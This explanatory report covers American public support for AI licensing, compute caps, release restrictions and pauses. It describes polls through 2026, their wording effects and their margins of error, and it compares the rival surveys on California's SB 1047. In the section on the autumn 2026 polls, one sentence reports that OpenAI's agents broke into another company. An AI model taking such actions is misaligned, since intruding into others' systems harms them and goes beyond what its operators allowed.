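# Public acceptance of AI licensing, compute caps and model-release restrictions

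## What are the three kinds of rule, and what counts as accepting them?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. To train one, a company runs thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. This produces a very large file of numbers, called the model's weights. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. Some developers keep the weights private and sell access to the model over the internet, while others publish the weights, which makes the model "open-weight".

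Under licensing, a developer must get official permission before it trains or releases a frontier model. A compute cap is a legal limit on how much computing power a developer may use to train a model, or anyone may install in one place. A release restriction delays, blocks or limits access to a finished model, including publication of its weights. The three overlap in practice, since a regulator who refuses a licence has also restricted a release. But they burden different people, and a poll about one is weak evidence about the others.

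### Licensing

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) gives the fullest description of a licence for AI, which it calls "approval regulation". A developer must demonstrate safety before the government clears it to train a model, publish the weights or open an API (the channel through which other companies' software sends requests to the model). The scheme borrows from American agencies that already work this way. The Food and Drug Administration oversees a drug from early research through trials to the market. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission issues one permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to operate it, which correspond fairly closely to permission to train a model and then permission to release it.

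Some AI companies once asked for something similar. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told senators that the government should consider "licensing or registration requirements" for models above some level of capability. Microsoft endorsed a licensing regime the same month and wanted a new regulator to run it. The Center for AI Policy's *Support for Licensing* (2023) collects both statements.

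The clearest current proposal is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the bill would pause development of the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy such a system, and some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also ban superintelligence outright. The article says it is unlikely to pass Congress.

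A bill can create licenses without requiring AI companies to hold one. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill of July 2026, would have the Commerce Department license the independent organisations that assess AI companies, not the companies themselves, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The commerce secretary could still suspend a company's development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk", but the company would not need permission to begin.

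A licence binds a few large developers directly and affects everyone else indirectly. Users may wait longer for a new model or pay more for it, and people whose jobs depend on these tools may also wait longer. Licensing is harder on open-weight developers than on closed ones, because they cannot recall published weights if the regulator reverses its decision, whereas a company that sells access can switch its model off.

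### Compute caps

Regulators measure training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, usually in FLOP (floating-point operations). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), is the most detailed proposal for a true cap. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. Their treaty, led by the United States and China, would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, so the treaty combines a cap with a licence. Smaller runs would remain unrestricted. The treaty would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

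A cap at that level would bind many more people than the leading laboratories. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Both are open-weight models, and the cap would prevent developers from training new ones on that scale. A university department or small company with a modest cluster of chips would have to move the chips to a monitored site. *The Closing Window* (2026), which builds on the same treaty, also proposes restricting research that makes training more efficient, because better methods let a developer train a dangerous model within the computing limit.

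Some existing laws also set compute thresholds, but these trigger duties for developers and don't limit how large a model they may train. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and New York's RAISE Act applies to developers whose models took more than 10^26. In New York, a company planning a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP would have to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. In Europe, it would have to meet the AI Act's extra duties for systemic risk. Both laws would allow the run if the company met these duties. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would prohibit it, however careful the company was, because it is two hundred times the treaty's cap. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) adds that the existing thresholds determine what developers must do but leave mostly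 open who may have the model afterwards, so they are not release restrictions either.

Two measures come closer to a compute cap. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule set country-by-country limits on exports of AI chips, but the Commerce Department rescinded it in May 2025. Some American towns have also stopped the construction of data centres. Voters in Monterey Park, California, for example, approved a permanent ban in June 2026. Such a ban limits computing power in one place, but the usual complaints against data centres concern water, electricity and noise, so a person's opposition to one nearby doesn't show what they think about how large a model OpenAI may train.

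### Release restrictions

The United States has briefly tried one of these. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, wherever they were. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the order was legally an export-licence requirement, which the department imposed by confidential letter. Anthropic switched both models off for everybody rather than try to sort its customers by nationality. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, reported that the department later lifted the controls and that access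 began to return on 1 July.

The episode shows that such a rule can burden people well beyond its formal target. The order named one company and restricted foreigners, but American customers also lost access, as did businesses whose internal software automatically sent requests to the models. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

### The law at the end of 2026

Neither US federal law nor any state requires a licence to train or release a frontier model, and the EU's threshold does not amount to a licence requirement. Since 2023, China's internet regulator has required companies to file many public-facing generative AI services and complete a security assessment before launch, which in practice works much like permission to release. This is a different sort of licence, because it depends on a service's power to influence public opinion rather than on whether the model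 is at the frontier. No government is known to have a cap on training compute in force.

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and keep the means to shut a model down. Even that bill, which was stricter than the state's current law, would not have required developers to get permission in advance. Its successor, SB 53, has applied since January 2026 and requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days.

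New York and Illinois have followed with similar laws. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups all three states' laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The New York act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), its strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must report critical incidents within 72 hours and publish a transparency report before each new model. They must also register with the state. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation of the act and up to $3 million for later ones. Registration is the closest any of these laws comes to licensing, but a company registers by supplying information, and no official decides whether its model is safe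 enough to release. The Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect in 2027 and adds independent audits, which start in 2028 according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's summary of the new rules.

Current federal policy is voluntary. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, invites developers to give the government access to their most cyber-capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Under section 3(c), the scheme does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". That clause does not bind Congress, and ten days later the Commerce Department used a different legal power against Anthropic. On 29 September six AI and chip companies signed the White House accord, which is also voluntary and not binding. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI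 Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in favour of licensing, objects that no American authority can halt a dangerous model before release. The Commerce Department's action suggests that the government can sometimes do so in practice, though the legal basis is contested.

This position may not last. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that one author of the FRONTIER Act is already rewriting it. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out recommendations that California published the same month. They would let the state order an emergency shutdown and "cap" recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to design its own successors. The recommendations are not law, and the cap would apply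 to a kind of research, not to an amount of computing. Mark and Scher expect courts to require a new act of Congress before any agency could run a federal licensing system.

### Support, acceptance, compliance and legitimacy

Almost nobody has lived under these rules, so nearly all the evidence about them comes from surveys. Support is a favourable answer to a survey question. Acceptance is the willingness to live with a rule once it applies, including among people who did not favour it. Compliance is doing what the rule requires, for whatever reason. Legitimacy is the belief that an authority has the right to make the rule and made it properly, and scholars disagree about where that belief comes from.

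A person can oppose a rule and still accept it. For example, a programmer in Ohio who builds tools on open-weight models might tell a pollster that she opposes requiring government approval before a model's weights are published. If Congress passes the law anyway, she might vote for a candidate who promises to repeal it, but meanwhile use approved models and turn down a colleague's copy of a banned one because she thinks an elected Congress was entitled to decide. If she turned it down only because she feared a fine, she would be complying without accepting the rule. Conversely, a man who told the same pollster that he favoured the law might not accept it in practice, and might look for leaked weights once his subscription lost its best model.

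In June 2026, Anthropic complied with a directive it did not support. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and said the technique behind the order had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic still disabled the models. Another firm, Legion Legaltech, challenged the directive's legitimacy in court, disputing whether the department had the authority to issue it.

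Opinion research is poorly suited to separating support for a rule from acceptance of it. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) reviewed surveys from North America and Europe and warned that what people think about something does not translate directly into how they act. The vast majority of the roughly 1,800 questions on AI in their database ask what people think, rather than what they feel or do. Polls can therefore measure support for a licence reasonably well, but researchers have to infer acceptance from what people say they would give up and from how they have behaved under other contested rules.

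### How the surveys work

The simplest survey question describes a rule and asks whether the respondent favours it. Respondents can say yes without giving anything up, and some people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer puts to them. A forced choice makes respondents pick between stated alternatives, such as "the government should approve powerful models before release" and "companies should decide for themselves when a model is ready". This reveals a trade-off that the simple question hides, but it also makes people with no opinion pick a side. The result depends heavily on which alternative the pollster offers, since a rule can look popular against "do nothing" and much less so against a milder rule.

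A conjoint experiment goes further by showing each respondent two imaginary proposals side by side and asking them to pick one, usually several times over. The proposals differ in, say, who enforces the rule, which models it covers and what it costs. A computer sets each feature at random, so the researcher can isolate the effect of a single feature by comparing how often people choose proposals with it and without it. To take an invented example, if respondents picked proposals with an independent regulator 56% of the time and proposals with an industry body 44% of the time, replacing the industry body with the regulator would raise a proposal's chance of being chosen by 12 percentage points, on average across the other features. These figures don't measure the level of support, because respondents had to choose one proposal even if they disliked both.

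In a survey with briefings, respondents read background material or arguments from both sides before they answer. This is useful for a subject that few people have thought about. To show that the briefing changed anyone's mind, the researcher needs a randomly chosen comparison group that did not read it. The answers also depend on who wrote the briefing. A description of a bill can act as a briefing even if the pollster doesn't intend it to, as rival polls on SB 1047 showed. Even when the briefing is fair, the survey measures what people would think if they had read it, and most voters will never read it.

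Polls also come with a margin of error, which covers only chance differences between samples. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a Washington group, asked 1,007 likely voters about a "formal review process" for the most advanced models before wide release. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports that 68% were in favour, with a margin of 4.2 points either way. On the usual convention, if the pollster repeated the survey many times in the same way, about 95 in 100 results would fall within 4.2 points of the figure for the whole population being sampled. The plausible range is therefore about 64% to 72%.

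The textbook formula for the margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share in favour and n is the number of respondents. For 1,007 people, it gives 3.1 points when p is 0.5, the value that produces the largest margin. The published margin of 4.2 points is probably larger because it allows for weighting, in which the pollster counts some respondents more heavily so that the sample resembles the electorate. A simple random sample of about 540 people would have the same 4.2-point margin.

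Smaller groups have wider margins of error. The same poll found 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans in favour. If each party supplied about a third of the sample, the margin on each figure would be around 7 points, and the margin on the 12-point gap between them would be around 10. A gap probably exists, but the poll gives only a very rough estimate of its size.

These calculations cover only sampling error. They don't account for people who never answer surveys, the order of the questions or, most importantly, the wording. The AI Policy Institute's question did not specify what would happen to a model that failed its review, so the 68% may include some respondents who pictured a public report and others who pictured a government veto.

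## How much support do licensing, compute caps and release restrictions have?

In American polls, large majorities want someone outside the company to check the most powerful models before release, and most people prefer approval by a government board to no regulation. Support for compute caps is harder to judge because the most relevant survey question is from 2023 and is about banning certain data centres. Pollsters' questions about release restrictions have mainly been about keeping models away from foreign adversaries. Support for these measures ranges from 20% to 89%, and much of that variation comes from the alternative each pollster offered.

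### Licensing

The clearest question about licensing comes from a poll that the AI Policy Institute ran with the newsletter Transformer on 19–21 January 2025. The 1,228 respondents, who answered online, compared three approaches two at a time. AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Toplines* gives the wording:

- Under "safety mandates", companies would have to take safety and security measures. They could release their most advanced models only after a government oversight board certified that they had accounted for extreme risks, including bioweapons and cyberattacks.
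- Under "no regulation", users would be responsible for illegal uses of AI, and developers would face no additional rules.
- Under a "ban", nobody could build systems larger than the existing ones until research had shown that bigger systems would be safe.

Respondents preferred safety mandates, which involved certification by a board, to no regulation by 73% to 7%, with 20% unsure. They also preferred the mandates to the ban by 58% to 20%, and the ban to no regulation by 48% to 18%. A majority chose certification over both a weaker and a stricter policy, which is stronger evidence of support than approval of a single proposal.

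Still, the 73% is for a package, so some respondents may have liked the security standards, or wanted something done about bioweapons, and given little thought to the board. The board also acts only after the company has trained the model. The licence Mark and Scher describe would also require permission before training, which the poll didn't ask about.

Newer polls also find support, but their questions are less precise. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) surveyed 1,690 adults and found that 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, while 80% supported federal authority to block a risky system. The 80% figure is the better guide to support for licensing, because a review that nobody can enforce isn't a licence. The 9-point difference suggests that some people want an outside check without giving the government a veto.

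Voters in politically contested areas similarly favoured a new federal AI agency and a government-designed safety test, according to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows*. Likely voters in both parties also preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the June survey in which 68% backed a formal review.

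### Compute caps

No major American poll appears to have asked whether the government should limit training to a stated number of operations. The AI Policy Institute's January 2025 poll came fairly close by asking about a ban that would freeze the size of AI systems, since larger systems generally take more computing power to train. When the alternative was no regulation, 48% of respondents chose the ban, but only 20% chose it when the alternative was certification. At least 28% of respondents therefore chose the ban only in the first comparison, which suggests that many of them wanted some control over developers but did not particularly want a limit on size.

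The other evidence comes from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the Sentience Institute runs to track opinion on AI. The Sentience Institute reports that 64% of respondents to the survey's 2023 supplement supported a global ban on data centres large enough to train AI systems smarter than humans. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports that 1,099 American adults answered between May and July 2023, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average answer was 4.64, not far above the midpoint of 4, which makes support look weaker than the percentage does.

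Some of that support probably comes from people's tendency to agree with whatever they read. The Sentience Institute notes that in the same survey, 71% agreed that they supported government regulation that slows AI development, yet 37% agreed that they opposed it. Those figures add up to 108%, so some people must have agreed with both statements.

The averages allow a rough correction for the tendency to agree with statements. Suppose this tendency raises every average by the same amount, *b*, and true average support for slowing AI is *s*. The supportive statement should then average *s* + *b*, and the opposing statement (8 − *s*) + *b*, because subtracting a score from 8 reverses a seven-point scale. The two add up to 8 + 2*b*. Bullock and colleagues report averages of 4.90 and 3.40, which add up to 8.30, so *b* is 0.15. Subtracting 0.15 from the data-centre result leaves 4.49, which is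 still on the supportive side. This suggests that the tendency to agree did not produce the majority on its own, although it may not have affected every question equally.

A bigger problem is that respondents may simply have reacted to the words "smarter than humans", which appeared in both the data-centre question and another question in the same survey. In that other question, 63% supported a ban on developing artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most kinds of mental work) if it was smarter than humans. The average response was 4.66, almost identical to the figure for data centres. A person could want to stop superhuman AI and still object to a cap as low as the 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose. The AIMS question included no number and no example of an existing model that the ban would have stopped.

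#### Opposition to local data centres

Polls on local data centres are more recent and much more common, but opposition to a local data centre is not necessarily support for limiting computing power. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in March, 65% of 1,397 adults opposed an AI data centre in their community and 24% supported one. When Quinnipiac asked again in September, 72% were opposed, according to 최's Korean news report, *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차*.

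But opponents were mostly concerned about local effects. In March, a Quinnipiac University poll offered them three possible reasons, and 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. The list did not include the dangers of AI, so the poll doesn't show whether some also wanted to hold the technology back. Traders Union's *U.S. voters show resistance to AI data center expansion, Reuters/Ipsos poll finds* reports that in a June 2026 poll, 57% opposed a data centre in their community and 77% worried about electricity bills. This appears to be the survey for which Ipsos (2026) lists 4,531 interviews.

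Comparing heavy AI users with non-users gives better evidence on whether hostility to AI drives opposition to data centres. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) found 49% against new data centres in their area in February and March, with 21% in favour and 30% neutral. The neutral option probably explains why opposition was so much lower than in Quinnipiac's March poll. In a second wave of 1,320 adults in June and July, 64% of people who didn't use AI were opposed, as were 60% of both light and heavy users. Yet Annenberg's analysis found that the heaviest users were the most optimistic about what AI would do for the country. If hostility to AI were driving the opposition, heavy users should have been much less opposed than everyone else.

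A local ban on data centres does not limit training the way a compute cap would. If a town refuses a data centre and the developer builds it two states away, the neighbours have what they wanted and the company can train the same model. A developer might instead win the neighbours over by paying for its own electricity and using less water, and then train a model far above any proposed cap. *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) found that the most appealing approach to building more data centres was one that protected consumers from high costs and environmental damage. People who prefer that approach want conditions on construction that a training cap would not meet.

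### Release restrictions

The best-documented poll question about restricting access asked whether Congress should make it illegal to export powerful AI models to China and other potential adversaries. In the AI Policy Institute's January 2025 poll, 63% said yes, 15% said no and 23% didn't know. Respondents first read supporters' warning that terrorists could use American models in cyber and biological attacks, and opponents' argument that export controls would hurt small companies, raise the cost of AI and be hard to enforce without threatening open-source models.

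The question about an export ban is the closest any of these polls comes to asking about open weights, though it isn't very close. People in China can download published weights too, so a strict ban might well stop a company from publishing them. But a respondent could easily have pictured a sale to a Chinese company without considering how the rule would affect an American student who runs open models on a laptop. No major poll appears to have asked directly whether developers should be free to publish the weights of a frontier model.

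The wording about adversaries matters because it lets people support a restriction that falls on someone else. The January 2025 poll did not mention that Americans might also lose access, as they did after the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic. Support was lower when a question posed a direct trade-off, even though it still mentioned adversaries. In that question, 52% thought it more important to keep powerful models out of the hands of America's enemies, while 27% put developers' freedom to innovate first.

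An earlier poll by the institute asked about release more generally. According to Tech Newsday's *US voters strongly prefer a cautious approach to AI*, 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" that would prevent the release of tools terrorists or foreign adversaries could exploit. The alternative was to move quickly to build the most powerful systems. Few people want terrorists to have such tools, so the wording probably inflated support for restricting release.

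Pollsters have asked even less about staged access, in which a developer gives a model to a few trusted users before everyone else. The closest question, about child safety, is in Fathom's *AI Governance*, a report on a spring 2026 survey. The public split between verifying that a product is safe before launch and letting companies deploy faster while someone monitors the results. Support for advance approval was therefore much lower than Verasight's 89%, perhaps because Fathom's respondents had a reasonable alternative to choose. However, a question about children's products doesn't establish what people want for frontier models.

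### Pauses and bans on superintelligence

A pause goes further than licensing because it temporarily stops all work above some level of capability, but polls still find majority support for one. In the Sentience Institute's 2023 AIMS survey, 69% favoured a six-month pause on AI development. In Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), 67% of 1,509 adults favoured a pause on systems that can outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations were in place. Of all respondents, 36% strongly favoured the pause, while 16% opposed it and 17% were unsure.

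The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised the best-known open letter for a pause in 2023, polled 2,000 adults in the autumn of 2025. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers had proved it safe. Asked about superhuman AI, 64% thought that nobody should ever build it, or that nobody should build it until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. People were a little less cautious about "expert-level" AI, which 17% never wanted developed and 40% wanted halted until it was safe and controllable.

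These majorities are hard to reconcile with the 20% who preferred a ban on larger systems to certification by a board. The most likely explanation is that the 2023 AIMS survey and Verasight's survey asked about a pause by itself, so people who wanted stricter rules could only say so by supporting a pause. A pause "until it is safe" also resembles a licence, since in both cases the developer waits for evidence of safety. Some people who supported a pause would probably have been content with approval before release if the surveys had offered it.

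The bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar combines a pause and licensing with a ban on superintelligence. In September 2026, the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the proposal, and Common Dreams reports that over two-thirds agreed with it. Respondents judged the parts together, so the poll does not show whether the ban raised or lowered support.

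### The national polls of autumn 2026

By September 2026, AI safety was in the news nearly every day. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, and the heads of several AI companies had called for slower development. Two large polls measured public opinion that month.

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), released on 30 September, found that 86% of respondents supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. Because the question included this drawback, the result is stronger evidence of support than if it had been left out. But the question didn't specify who would write the standards or whether a company would need permission before release, so people who want a federal licence and people who want an industry laboratory to certify models could both have supported it.

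The same poll asked what American AI companies should do about the pace of development. Thirty per cent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down for the same purpose, a total of 77%. El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that 14% wanted the current pace and 5% a faster one. However, 최 also reports that 69% thought it important to stay competitive with China.

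Reuters/Ipsos found much less support for a slowdown than Quinnipiac did. In its poll of 1,277 adults, which ended on 20 September, 55% said slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent disaster*. The other 32% were unsure or didn't answer, while only about 4% fell outside Quinnipiac's four options. Quinnipiac also gave people a reason to slow down by tying it to safety evaluation. These differences could easily explain the 22-point gap between the two polls, which were taken within days of each other. When Reuters/Ipsos made people choose, 73% put safe and responsible development first and 23% put staying ahead of other countries first.

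An October poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, had similar results, with 64% of Americans saying AI is moving too fast (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). The Sentience Institute found that 49% held this view in 2023. The two surveys used different methods, so the 15-point difference is only a rough sign of growing concern.

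*Public Perspectives on AI Governance* (Short and Casper, 2025) reports a March 2025 survey of 300 working adults in California, Illinois and New York about 18 proposals. Majorities backed 17 of them, with support reaching 91% for labelling AI-generated content, but only 38% supported slowing the overall pace of AI development. The margin of error would be about 5.5 points even for a random sample of this size, and the survey predates the events of 2026. The respondents had no general objection to regulation, since 75% of all their answers were favourable, but they seem to have distinguished between making AI safer and having less of it. That distinction is unfavourable to compute caps, which work by holding development back.

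### Which measures draw the most support?

The table groups the main American results by type of rule. Where it gives two figures, the first is the share in favour and the second is the share against or the share choosing the stated alternative.

| Measure | Question | Sponsor or report, and date | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Board certification before release, or no regulation | AI Policy Institute, January 2025 | 1,228 online | 73%–7% |
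| Licensing | Board certification, or a ban on larger systems | AI Policy Institute, January 2025 | 1,228 online | 58%–20% |
| Licensing (near equivalent) | Independent review before deployment | Verasight, published July 2026 | 1,690 adults | 89% |
| Licensing or release restriction | Federal power to block a risky system | Verasight, published July 2026 | 1,690 adults | 80% |
| Compute cap (near equivalent) | Ban on systems larger than existing ones, or no regulation | AI Policy Institute, January 2025 | 1,228 online | 48%–18% |
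| Compute cap (near equivalent) | Global ban on data centres able to train smarter-than-human AI | Sentience Institute, May–July 2023 | 1,099 adults | 64% |
| Release restriction | Ban on exporting powerful models to adversaries | AI Policy Institute, January 2025 | 1,228 online | 63%–15% |
| Pause | Pause until stronger regulations are in place | Verasight, July–August 2025 | 1,509 adults | 67%–16% |
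| Conditional or permanent ban | No superhuman AI until safe, or never | Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 adults | 64% |
| Pause, licence and ban together | Sanders–Casar proposal | Data for Progress, reported by Common Dreams, September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely voters | Over two-thirds |
| General safety rule | Independent standards, even if AI slows down | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 1,202 adults | 86%–9% |
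| Slowdown | Slowing AI is a good thing, or a bad thing | Reuters/Ipsos, reported by The Straits Times, September 2026 | 1,277 adults | 55%–13% |
| Slowdown | Slow the overall pace of AI development | Short and Casper, March 2025 | 300 working adults in three states | 38% |

Comparisons within one poll are the safest because the sample and date are the same. The January 2025 poll compared certification and a ban on larger systems each with no regulation, and certification did 25 points better than the ban. Certification also won when the two were compared directly. On this evidence, Americans prefer licensing to anything like a cap. The export ban's 63% cannot be compared with either result, because the question included arguments and involved a foreign enemy.

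Polling data are scarcest on the most technical rules, and pollsters have mostly ignored open weights, numerical compute caps and permission to train. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 adults for the research organisation RAND, in which 78% rated the importance of overseeing the most capable AI at 6 or higher out of 10. The researchers also asked who should run this oversight, but they deliberately left out specific regulatory tools, partly because people's knowledge of those tools "may still be emerging".

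The AI Policy Institute's results give some support to that caution. In its polling, 23% of respondents were unsure about mandatory cybersecurity standards. Only 43% favoured an independent foundation to support the federal standards agency, and 39% were unsure. At least as many would probably be unsure about a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

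## How firm is that support when the question or the arguments change?

Two polls of California voters, taken less than a week apart in August 2024, put support for the same AI bill, SB 1047, at 65% and 28%. Governor Newsom vetoed it the following month. Few voters can have read the bill, so their answers depended a good deal on how the pollster described it. Later surveys show similar but smaller differences. Support for oversight can vary by 20 points depending on the question, but opponents rarely outnumber supporters.

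### The rival polls on SB 1047

The high figure came from the AI Policy Institute, which runs its own polls and advocates stricter regulation. Its *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic’s Proposed Changes* reports that, of 1,000 voters polled on 4 and 5 August, 65% supported the bill and 25% opposed it.

The low figure came from *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024), a memo by Adam Rosenblatt of the polling firm Bold Decision. He reported that 28% of 1,005 likely voters were in support, 46% were opposed and 26% were neutral. He does not name a client in the memo, but The American Prospect attributes the poll to the California Chamber of Commerce, which publicised the result just before the legislature's final votes and defended the question.

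In September the AI Policy Institute ran another poll and agreed the wording with Dean Ball, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center who was sceptical of regulating AI. *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that 62% of 1,018 likely voters supported the bill and 25% opposed it.

The pollsters' descriptions of the bill had little in common:

- In a question from later in August, which drew 70% support, the AI Policy Institute presented the bill as a requirement to run safety tests. Developers would also be liable if a model caused catastrophic harm and they "did not take appropriate precautions".
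- Rosenblatt told respondents that a new state agency would determine how companies could develop AI models. "Small startup companies" might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they didn't carry out orders from "state bureaucrats", and some people thought such rules would drive investment and jobs out of California.
- The institute and Ball listed safety protocols, audits, a new state board and lawsuits by the attorney general. They then gave the opponents' warning about harm to open-source AI and the supporters' warning about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

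The most important difference is probably that Rosenblatt never said what the bill was for. His question did not mention safety, testing or catastrophic harm, so anyone who knew the bill only from his description had little reason to want it. He also said the burden would fall on small startups, although the bill covered only developers who spent more than $100 million on training a model. Just beforehand, he had told respondents that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years, which would have made the warning about losing jobs more alarming.

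The institute's description leaned the other way, since few people object to making a careless company pay for a catastrophe.

Rosenblatt also offered a neutral option, which may have attracted some lukewarm supporters, but this explains very little of the gap. Among people who took a side, 38% supported the bill in his poll and 71% in the joint poll, a difference of 33 points, compared with 34 points between the published figures. How much each phrase affected support is unknown, because no pollster randomly assigned respondents to different wordings.

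Even in the joint poll, which had the fairest question, the bill's initial lead of 37 points shrank as respondents heard more. When the pollsters set out fuller arguments, including the claim that national government should deal with long-term risks, 54% sided with supporters and 28% with opponents, a lead of 26 points. The pollsters then named prominent people on each side and added the critics' argument that vague, burdensome rules would hurt startups, and the lead fell to 15 points, with 48% siding with supporters and 33% with opponents.

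That last result is hard to interpret because respondents may have reacted to the people named as well as to the arguments. Nancy Pelosi was among the critics, and only 50% of Democrats sided with the bill's supporters, although 68% had initially favoured it. But the critics' case was now quite close to Rosenblatt's, and more respondents still sided with the supporters than with the critics once they had also heard the supporters' reply.

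Poll results also differed on which level of government should act. Rosenblatt found that 51% thought AI safety policy was best handled at the federal level and 25% at the state level. In the joint poll, 47% wanted California to take the lead if Congress did nothing, and 34% wanted to leave regulation to the federal government. Many people presumably prefer a national law but would rather have a state law than none.

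About 60% is therefore a reasonable estimate of support for SB 1047 among Californians who had heard a fair description of it. Rosenblatt's 28% is a rough indication of what support might be if voters heard only from the bill's opponents.

### Eight questions to the same voters

The AI Policy Institute's national survey of June 2026 allows a cleaner comparison because the pollster, dates and sample stay the same. The institute asked 1,007 likely voters about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. The exact wording is in the institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), and the figures by age are in its *AI Crosstabs* (2026).

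| Question | For oversight | Against, or for the alternative | For oversight, aged 18–34 | For oversight, aged 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 75% | 84% |
| A bill requiring companies to test models before release | 71% | 13% | 46% | 83% |
| Focus on safety review, or on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% | 55% | 78% |
| Formal review before release, or light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% | 53% | 79% |
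| Required review, or voluntary review | 65% | 22% | 50% | 74% |
| A formal review process before release | 65% | 19% | 44% | 74% |
| Government-led standards, or company-led standards | 62% | 24% | 49% | 75% |
| Government testing for national security risks | 59% | 23% | 51% | 64% |

Mandatory standards did best partly because they were compared with a weak alternative, no regulation. Support for mandatory government standards was 16 points lower when the alternative was standards that companies would write and check themselves.

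Support was 71% for requiring companies to run the tests and 59% for having government experts run them. Respondents to both questions read that critics feared slower innovation and too much government power over AI. Some voters may want testing but be uneasy about government testers. The questions also differed in other ways. For example, only the company tests would have been compulsory.

None of the eight questions specified what would happen to a model that failed, so even the highest figure does not measure support for licensing.

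The institute also left out of its range a less popular proposal, working with other countries on shared safety standards, which 55% supported and 26% opposed. Respondents had just read opponents' warning that adversaries like China would continue without restrictions.

The institute reports using split-sample experiments, in which different people see different versions of a question, but its detailed tables list 1,006 or 1,007 respondents for each of the eight versions. Chance differences between samples therefore can't explain the range. However, respondents who had already answered one question about oversight may have tried to be consistent in the next, so the survey could understate how much the wording would move people who saw only one version.

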